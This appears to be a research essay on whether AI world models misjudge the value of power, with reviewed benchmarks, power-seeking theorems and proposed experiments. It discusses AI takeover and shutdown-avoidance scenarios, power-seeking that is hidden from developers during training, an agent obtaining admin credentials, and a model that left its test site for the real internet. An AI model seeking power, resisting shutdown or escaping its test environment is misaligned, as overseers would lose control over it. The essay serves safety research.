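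*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports a broader test of 2,170 predictions of how terminals, websites, phones and other tools respond. A separate language model scored each prediction against the real response. GPT-5.4 scored 58 out of 100 overall, with 66 on software engineering tools and 37 on web searches. The Qwen Team's own model, trained for this task, scored 59 overall. Factual content was the weakest part of the predictions. A model can often work out what a program will print by following the code, but it needs to know facts about the world to predict search results.

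### Why text might cover power well

News, history and biography contain far more about rulers, generals and large firms than about ordinary people. A robot's data includes the hall behind the twenty-step lock only as often as the robot gets through, but when one person reaches a powerful position, thousands of others can write about it. If language models are more accurate about subjects that appear often in text, they should be relatively accurate about powerful people.

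There is good evidence that language models are more accurate about things that are mentioned often. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reviews earlier work, including two studies from 2023. Mallen and colleagues found models unreliable on less popular facts, and Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. In Li's own test, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work when the scientist had only 10 to 50 citations. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that improved training methods don't make up for obscurity.

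Other recent studies compare popular and rare subjects directly. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's long answers had factual accuracy scores of 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) groups 600 subjects by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, contains about them. DeepSeek V3.2 got 37% of its statements right for the least popular group and 48% for the most popular. It produced 35% of the known facts for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% of the known facts in every group, so popularity doesn't help every model. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that across recent studies, accuracy falls as knowledge gets rarer.

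But these studies measure popularity or obscurity, not power. A film star may be the subject of thousands of articles and have little power, while an engineer who controls a national payment system may not appear in any. Text plausibly covers most positions of power well, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

### Why text might cover power poorly

A large amount of text about a powerful position may contain little evidence about the options there. Thousands of books describe Napoleon's invasion of Russia, but they all describe the same invasion, and none can record what would have happened if he had stayed at home. This is like having thousands of copies of the robot's trip through one door. Suppose five rulers tried a strategy and it worked for three. The estimated success rate is 60%, with a standard error of 22 percentage points, and more books about those five rulers would not reduce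 that error.

Writers also choose which cases to describe. Suppose 1,000 firms try a risky strategy and 100 succeed. If each success gets 20 pages and each failure gets one, then 2,000 of the 2,900 pages, or 69%, are about success. A model that treated frequency in text as probability would put the chance of success at 69% instead of 10%, and a planner using it would greatly overrate the strategy. Text could instead overrepresent failure, because fallen dictators and bankrupt companies also make good stories. Text also contains statistics on how often firms fail, which a model could use to correct the bias.

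The problem is greater for an AI system that uses text to predict its own future. The powerful actors in historical text are human, while AI systems with similar power appear mainly in fiction and speculation. Novelists choose outcomes to suit the plot, so their stories are weak evidence about what would happen. A model might learn how a power grid works from engineering manuals and how people respond to a new government from history, but still mispredict how people would respond to an AI system that took control of the grid. People might try to disconnect the system or refuse to follow its instructions.

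The large amount of text about human rulers could make this worse. Li cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that popular knowledge can suppress less popular knowledge and lead models to make things up. If the same happens with predictions, a model might treat an AI system in power as if it were a human ruler, even when its training text included something more relevant. The study concerned facts rather than predictions, so this is only a possibility.

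### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

Knowing many facts about powerful people is different from being able to predict the effects of one's own actions in a position like theirs. Business software is a useful test of this predictive ability because one change by someone with the right access can automatically trigger many others.

In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a simulated company with more than 4,000 such rules. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. One rule lowers the clearance of anyone who has more than three items, and another then takes away any item that requires a higher clearance. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded. Leading models scored below 30% when asked to predict all the changes an action would cause.

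These hidden effects also made the agents' work unreliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the direct response to each action, it completed 32% of tasks, but it completed only 4% without breaking a constraint. When the researchers also showed it a log of every change, these figures rose to 58% and 30%.

In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difficulty was missing information or poor reasoning. They created fictional company databases and asked models which fields an action would change, with and without access to the company's rules. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes that were predicted, occurred or both. If a model predicts ten changes, and ten occur but only five of the predicted changes are among them, it scores 5/15, or 33%.

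| Model | Without the company's rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 40% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 10% | 40% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, trained on other simulated companies | 11% | 51% |

Without the rules, neither general knowledge nor records from other companies helped much. This suggests that a model doesn't learn what power can do in a particular organisation by reading about powerful people. But an administrator can usually look up the rules, so gaining a powerful position may also give an agent the information it needs to predict the effects of its actions. The agent's model would then be least accurate before it gained access and could improve quickly afterwards.

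Reading the rules still left more than half of the score out of reach for most models, and rules are only part of what determines the effects of power. Rivals and allies matter too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, studied these effects in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. They saved a game, changed something such as a civilisation's treasury or cities, and ran both the changed and unchanged versions. Eleven language models predicted how much difference the change would make. Their score was

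1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

A model scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts no effect. If extra gold raises a civilisation's score by 10 points and the model predicts a rise of 25, the model scores 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, so they would have done better by predicting no effect. Most predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones. The game's randomness limits the best possible score to about 0.39. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 with tools and a game manual, so information about the environment helped here too. Models that were good at forecasting an undisturbed game were not consistently good at predicting the effects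 of changes.

If models overreact in the same way when they plan, they may overestimate what more money or territory would bring. But the researchers made the changes, not the models, and the scores average over strong and weak civilisations, so they don't show whether the errors grow with power.

Other experiments put models in powerful roles but don't measure prediction accuracy directly. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Even counting each model's best run, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than that. Every model did worse than a simple program with fixed rules. The benchmark scores the company's final cash, so a low score could result from poor prediction or poor planning.

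In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, they predicted the rival's next move before choosing their own. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, which illustrates how other actors' reactions can undermine an attempt to use power. However, the rivals were also language models, and the models predicted what a rival would do next, not how its behaviour would change if they acted differently.

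### Measuring empowerment from text

To find out whether language models are least accurate in option-rich states, researchers need a way to measure options in text environments. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed one called EELMA. Simply counting the states an agent can reach doesn't work well with text, because one state can have many descriptions. EELMA works from transcripts instead:

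1. It samples what the agent saw at some point, what it did, and what it saw a random number of steps later.
2. A neural network turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state end up with similar numbers.
3. One part of the network learns to pick out the true later observation from observations in other transcripts, given what the agent saw and did. Another part learns the same task without being given the action.
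4. The average difference between their scores estimates how many bits of information the action provides about the future.

Suppose an administrator's panel later appears with probability 0.8 if the agent enters a valid password, but the average probability over everything the agent might do is 0.1. Seeing the panel after entering the password then contributes log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits to the average.

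Song and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. Unlike Salge and colleagues' measure, it depends on the choices the agent makes. Over one step in the hall with ten doors, a robot that uses every door equally often has the full 3.3 bits. If it uses one door on 90% of visits and splits the rest evenly, it has 0.8 bits, and if it always uses the same door, it has none. The measure therefore does not count options that the agent never uses.

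Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. They could calculate effective empowerment directly in these games, and EELMA's estimates ranked states much as the direct calculations did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had more still.

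With more boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the maximum possible, so the agents were using less of the control available to them in more complex environments. They may have predicted the effects of their actions poorly, but poor planning could also explain this.

The researchers also tested whether gaining access to a website's administration panel would show up as high empowerment. The agent, GPT-4o, had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so these are rough estimates. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames.

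High empowerment estimates did not always reflect useful control. On a copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B had a fairly high estimate partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 41% of runs. In a set of customer-service tasks, smaller models had higher estimates than larger ones because their invalid requests produced many different error messages.

Song and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the empowerment of states directly, and report that its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high. This gap may come mostly from the different scales, so it doesn't necessarily show that language models overrate options. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 and gave examples between 3 and 7, while the average true values were below 0.3 bits.

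### Could these transcripts show where predictions fail?

Song and colleagues compared empowerment with how well agents performed, not with how accurately a model predicts what happens next. But each step in their transcripts includes an observation, an action and the next observation, which is most of the data needed for that second comparison. Researchers could have a language model predict every next observation, then check whether its errors are larger in states with higher empowerment.

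The result would be hard to interpret on websites. A page with more links often has more text, which gives a model more to get wrong, so researchers would need to adjust for length, as Hansen and Wang adjusted for motion in video. States that few transcripts reach could have both unreliable empowerment estimates and large prediction errors, which might create a misleading correlation between the two. The transcripts also contain only actions the agent took, and MuZero's errors were largest for actions it was unlikely to take. Researchers would therefore need to try untaken actions in the simulator.

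The two games avoid most of these problems because researchers can calculate the true empowerment and the result of every possible action. However, the Tower of Hanoi would not be very informative over one step, because with four disks, 78 of the 81 arrangements allow three legal moves and the other three allow two. The grid is more suitable because an agent can have from one to four possible moves, depending on where it and the boxes are.

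## What does this mean for theorems and tests of power-seeking?

The theorems about power-seeking still apply to an agent that plans with a learned world model, but they describe the options in the model, which may differ from the agent's real options. Tests of power-seeking have a similar problem, because an agent may avoid power or seek it only because its model is wrong. In a simulation, researchers can check this by giving the same planner the true dynamics.

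### The theorem describes the model's options

A learned model with finitely many states and actions is itself an MDP. A planner that finds the best plan in the model is therefore an optimal agent in the world the model describes, and the 2021 theorem applies to that world. With an accurate floor plan, the very patient robot goes right for 10/11 of random goals. If its model contains only three of the hall's ten rooms, it goes right for 3/4. If the model contains only two of the hall's rooms and adds two nonexistent rooms off the corridor, the robot goes left for 3/5 of goals, toward the state with less real power.

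The theorem can also stop applying, because it requires the futures on one side to include an exact copy of those on the other. Suppose the model predicts the corridor correctly but gives each of the hall's doors only an 80% chance of leading to its own room, and otherwise has it lead to a random one of the other nine. In the model, the corridor has a guaranteed outcome but no door in the hall does, so the hall's futures don't include a copy of the corridor's.

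With uniformly random rewards, the robot still goes right for 82% of goals. But suppose one bad room is worth 0 and every other room is worth 1. If the bad room is off the hall, the robot goes left, because the hall now seems to carry a 2% risk of ending up there. This happens for ten of the eleven goals of this kind. With an accurate model, the robot would never have a reason to prefer the left, because it could always avoid the bad room from the hall.

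Tarsney uses similar agents to prove that no notion of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to rule out a few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make a few good outcomes likely. An uncertain model can therefore make the same hall attractive to one kind of agent and unattractive to the other.

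### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to favour larger sets of outcomes. It is enough for the agent to be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal can redirect it.

In their Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is best in two of them and survival in four, because swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns each assignment that favours death into one that favours survival. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead to the larger set, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. This holds for any agent whose choices depend only on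 the expected utility of outcomes, and even for one that picks an outcome at random.

Retargetability also depends on what the agent can find. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning program DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to its rewards could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli compare it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If that algorithm stays in the first room because a key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword.

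The result therefore covers unfamiliar states only if the agent can discover them or plan a route to them. Turner and Tadepalli used this to explain why the agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown. Resisting would have been optimal for most goals, but those agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions it required. Turner and Tadepalli expected better algorithms to be more retargetable. A more accurate world model could also make a planner more retargetable, even if the planner's goal and search method stayed the same.

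### Trained agents in new situations

Developers don't choose goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not describe the agents they train. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that behaviour, but they lead to different behaviour when the coin is somewhere else.

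They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while the agent can revisit some of the other states repeatedly. If shutdown is best under a given goal, swapping its reward with that of one of the revisitable states makes carrying on better. The swap changes only rewards in states that never came up in training, so the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one. If there are n states that the agent can revisit, it avoids shutdown for about n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit, or 91% if n is 10.

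A state counts toward n if the agent's expected discounted number of visits to it is more than one. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, the state counts only if it is one step away at γ = 0.5, but it can be up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9. The rooms behind the twenty-step lock would barely qualify at γ = 0.9.

The proof assumes that training puts no limits on what the agent wants in the new states, and that no training state can be reached from them. But it also assumes that the agent acts optimally there, so the agent must know how a region it has never visited works. If its model contained only two of ten real states to return to, the guaranteed share would fall from 91% to 67%. The theorem requires rewards of zero or more, so it wouldn't apply if the planner used MOReL's model, in which unfamiliar actions lead to a permanent state with negative rewards.

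These assumptions are more plausible for agents built on language models. Such an agent could learn from text how shutdown works, even if nobody ever rewarded or penalised it in a situation involving shutdown. In a robot that learns only from its own records, the two kinds of ignorance probably occur together. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't remove the difficulty, because it assumes the agent is already competent.

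### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's influential argument for AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), concerns systems that plan toward objectives, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, and have strategic awareness. This last condition means that the models a system plans with represent with reasonable accuracy what it would gain by getting and keeping power over people and its environment.

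A system whose model hides the value of power doesn't meet this condition, so the argument doesn't apply to it yet, and finding such a system wouldn't refute the argument. A system whose model exaggerates the value of power doesn't meet the condition either, but it may still try to seize power. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0 and carrying on as usual 0.6. If the system believes, based on its model, that a takeover has a 90% chance of success, it attempts one. If the true chance is 50%, the attempt is a mistake even by the system's own standards, but it could still do a lot of harm.

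Carlsmith discusses the objection that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train systems not to seek power. This would be harder if a system's tendency to seek power were hidden, because developers can penalise a grab for power only if the system attempts one or plans one where they can see it. A system that doesn't yet recognise the value of a powerful position would do neither, so the training might leave its goals unchanged.

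### Would agents seek power to a catastrophic degree?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't show what the argument for catastrophic risk needs. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

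Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if we swapped the two numbers, but that doesn't mean they came close to becoming one. Adding more crimes to the person's options would increase the number of swaps that favour crime, but not the person's chance of committing one. Similarly, a reasonably well-trained intelligent agent might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, however many harmful outcomes it could bring about.

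In a further objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would now favour going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do.

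Turner's earlier argument in *MDPs are not subjective* suggests a reply, because there the number of states depends on how the agent encodes the world. Suppose a patient agent can choose among ten rooms and a Dreamland of 100 states, and can stay in any of them. If its encoding distinguishes all 100 Dreamland states and their rewards are independent, it goes to Dreamland for 91% of random goals. If the encoding treats them as one state, it goes there for 9%. This keeps the theorem consistent, but to predict behavior with it, we would need to know how the agent's model groups states and whether its goals distinguish among them.

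Tarsney replied to an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024). He assumes only that agents maximise expected utility, not that they collect rewards step by step. Consider two positions, where the first lets an agent take any probability distribution over outcomes that the second offers and shift it towards whichever outcomes the agent prefers. Any agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will prefer the first position and accept some risk to reach it. In the takeover example, it would accept up to a 40% chance of failure.

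This partly answers the question of degree, because near-absolute power would tempt almost any such agent that had a good chance of getting it. Tarsney concedes that the result predicts much less in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The reply also doesn't show that trained agents' goals resemble random ones. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the range of goals to those that fit the training data but still draw at random from that range, the step Thorstad disputes.

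Thorstad is therefore right that the theorems alone don't show that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Model errors can affect power-seeking however that dispute is settled, because they can change how attractive power looks to an agent with any goal, whether or not the goal was drawn at random.

### What restraint and power grabs show

If a world model understates the value of options, an agent's restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave with a better model. A developer who tests the agent and then improves only its world model can't assume that the result still holds. If the model overstates the value of options, power-seeking may be a mistake that a more accurate model would remove. The behaviour alone doesn't show which error the model has, or whether it has one.

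In a simulation, researchers can test how a learned model's errors affect power-seeking by replacing the model with the true dynamics and keeping the goal, planner and horizon the same.

| Choice with the learned model | Choice with the true dynamics | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the powerful position | Avoids it | The goal doesn't favour power at this horizon |
| Avoids it | Seeks it | The model or a penalty hid its value |
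| Seeks it | Avoids it | The model exaggerated its value |
| Seeks it | Seeks it | The goal favours power |

The hub examples show both kinds of change. The planner that takes its estimates at face value would stop going to the hub with ten ordinary options if it had the true values. The planner that subtracts a penalty of 0.3 would always go to the hub with one good option if it had the true values and no penalty.

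Sims et al., Thakkar et al., and He et al. have all made this kind of replacement. They measured how well agents performed, but not whether the agents sought options.

Researchers would need to compare choices goal by goal, because overall rates can hide large differences. For example, errors much larger than the real differences between rooms change the very patient robot's choice for 17% of random goals. Half of these changes are from left to right and half are from right to left, so the robot goes right as often as it would without the errors.

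Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics corrects its predictions, but it also removes the uncertainty that a planner like MOPO penalises, so either change could affect the agent's behaviour. To separate the two effects, researchers could run a third version that uses the true dynamics but keeps the penalties calculated from the learned models. If the agent still avoids the powerful position, the penalty is enough to explain why, but if it now seeks the position, the model's wrong predictions were preventing it from doing so.

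Developers should also repeat the test at the longer horizon if they respond to a better model by letting the agent plan further ahead. Agents that learn value estimates from short rollouts need separate treatment, since Sims and colleagues found that using the true simulator could make these agents behave worse.

Nobody can give an agent the true dynamics of a real company or government, but developers can give it better information and see whether its choices change. The models that Nair and colleagues tested predicted the effects of actions much better when they could read a company's rules, so a test of restraint could compare an agent's behavior with and without such rules. If an agent leaves administrator rights alone only when it doesn't know what they do, it has not shown that it would leave them alone in general.

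### A direct test of the main claim

Whether models are less accurate in option-rich states is a simpler question, and researchers could answer it in small environments where they can calculate both POWER and model error. POWER has already been calculated in grid worlds, including a maze and an irregular grid of 220 cells, by drawing random reward functions, finding the best achievable value from every cell under each function, and averaging the results.

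Estimating POWER takes little computation. With five actions per cell and 1,000 rounds of updates, each reward function takes about 1.1 million simple operations on the larger grid. Ten thousand reward functions would take about 11 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. A sample of that size would typically estimate POWER to within about 0.005.

In the maze, short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. For far-sighted agents, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. The test should therefore use several values of γ. It should also include one-way doors and locked rooms, because POWER hardly varies between neighbouring cells when every move is reversible and γ is close to 1.

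Researchers would then train world models on data from sources such as random walks, journeys between random goals, expert play toward one goal, and exploration by a curious agent. They would measure how often each method reaches states with high POWER. For the main comparison, they would place the agent in every state equally often, so that rarity could not explain any remaining difference in error.

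Even when all states are visited equally often, those with more exits have fewer records of each exit, as in the jamming-door example. Researchers should therefore run the test once with equal visits per state and once with equal records per exit. If error rises with POWER only in the first version, dilution is the cause. If it rises in both, having many options makes a state harder to model for some other reason.

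The doors in the environments need to be equally reliable, since states where actions work reliably tend to have more POWER and be easier to predict. The doors could all follow one rule in half of the environments and each work differently in the other half. Comparing the two halves would show how much a model can make up for a lack of data by generalising. The researchers should also average errors over all available actions, because an average weighted by the data would mostly reflect the exits that the collector took most often.

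The same experiment could show whether errors hide or exaggerate options. Researchers would calculate POWER again using the learned model's dynamics and subtract the true figure. For the hall with ten rooms, a model that contains only three gives a POWER of 0.75 instead of 0.91, so it hides options. A model that adds ten imaginary rooms gives 0.95, so it exaggerates them. POWER levels off as rooms are added, so the second error looks small even though it doubles the number of rooms. Counting how many goals lead the planner to a different choice would show whether the error matters.

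Results from one grid would be weak evidence, even if the grid were large, because neighbouring cells have similar POWER and much of what the model learns about one cell applies to the cells around it, so their errors are not independent. Testing many small environments with different layouts would give a more reliable answer and show whether the result depends on a particular arrangement of doors.
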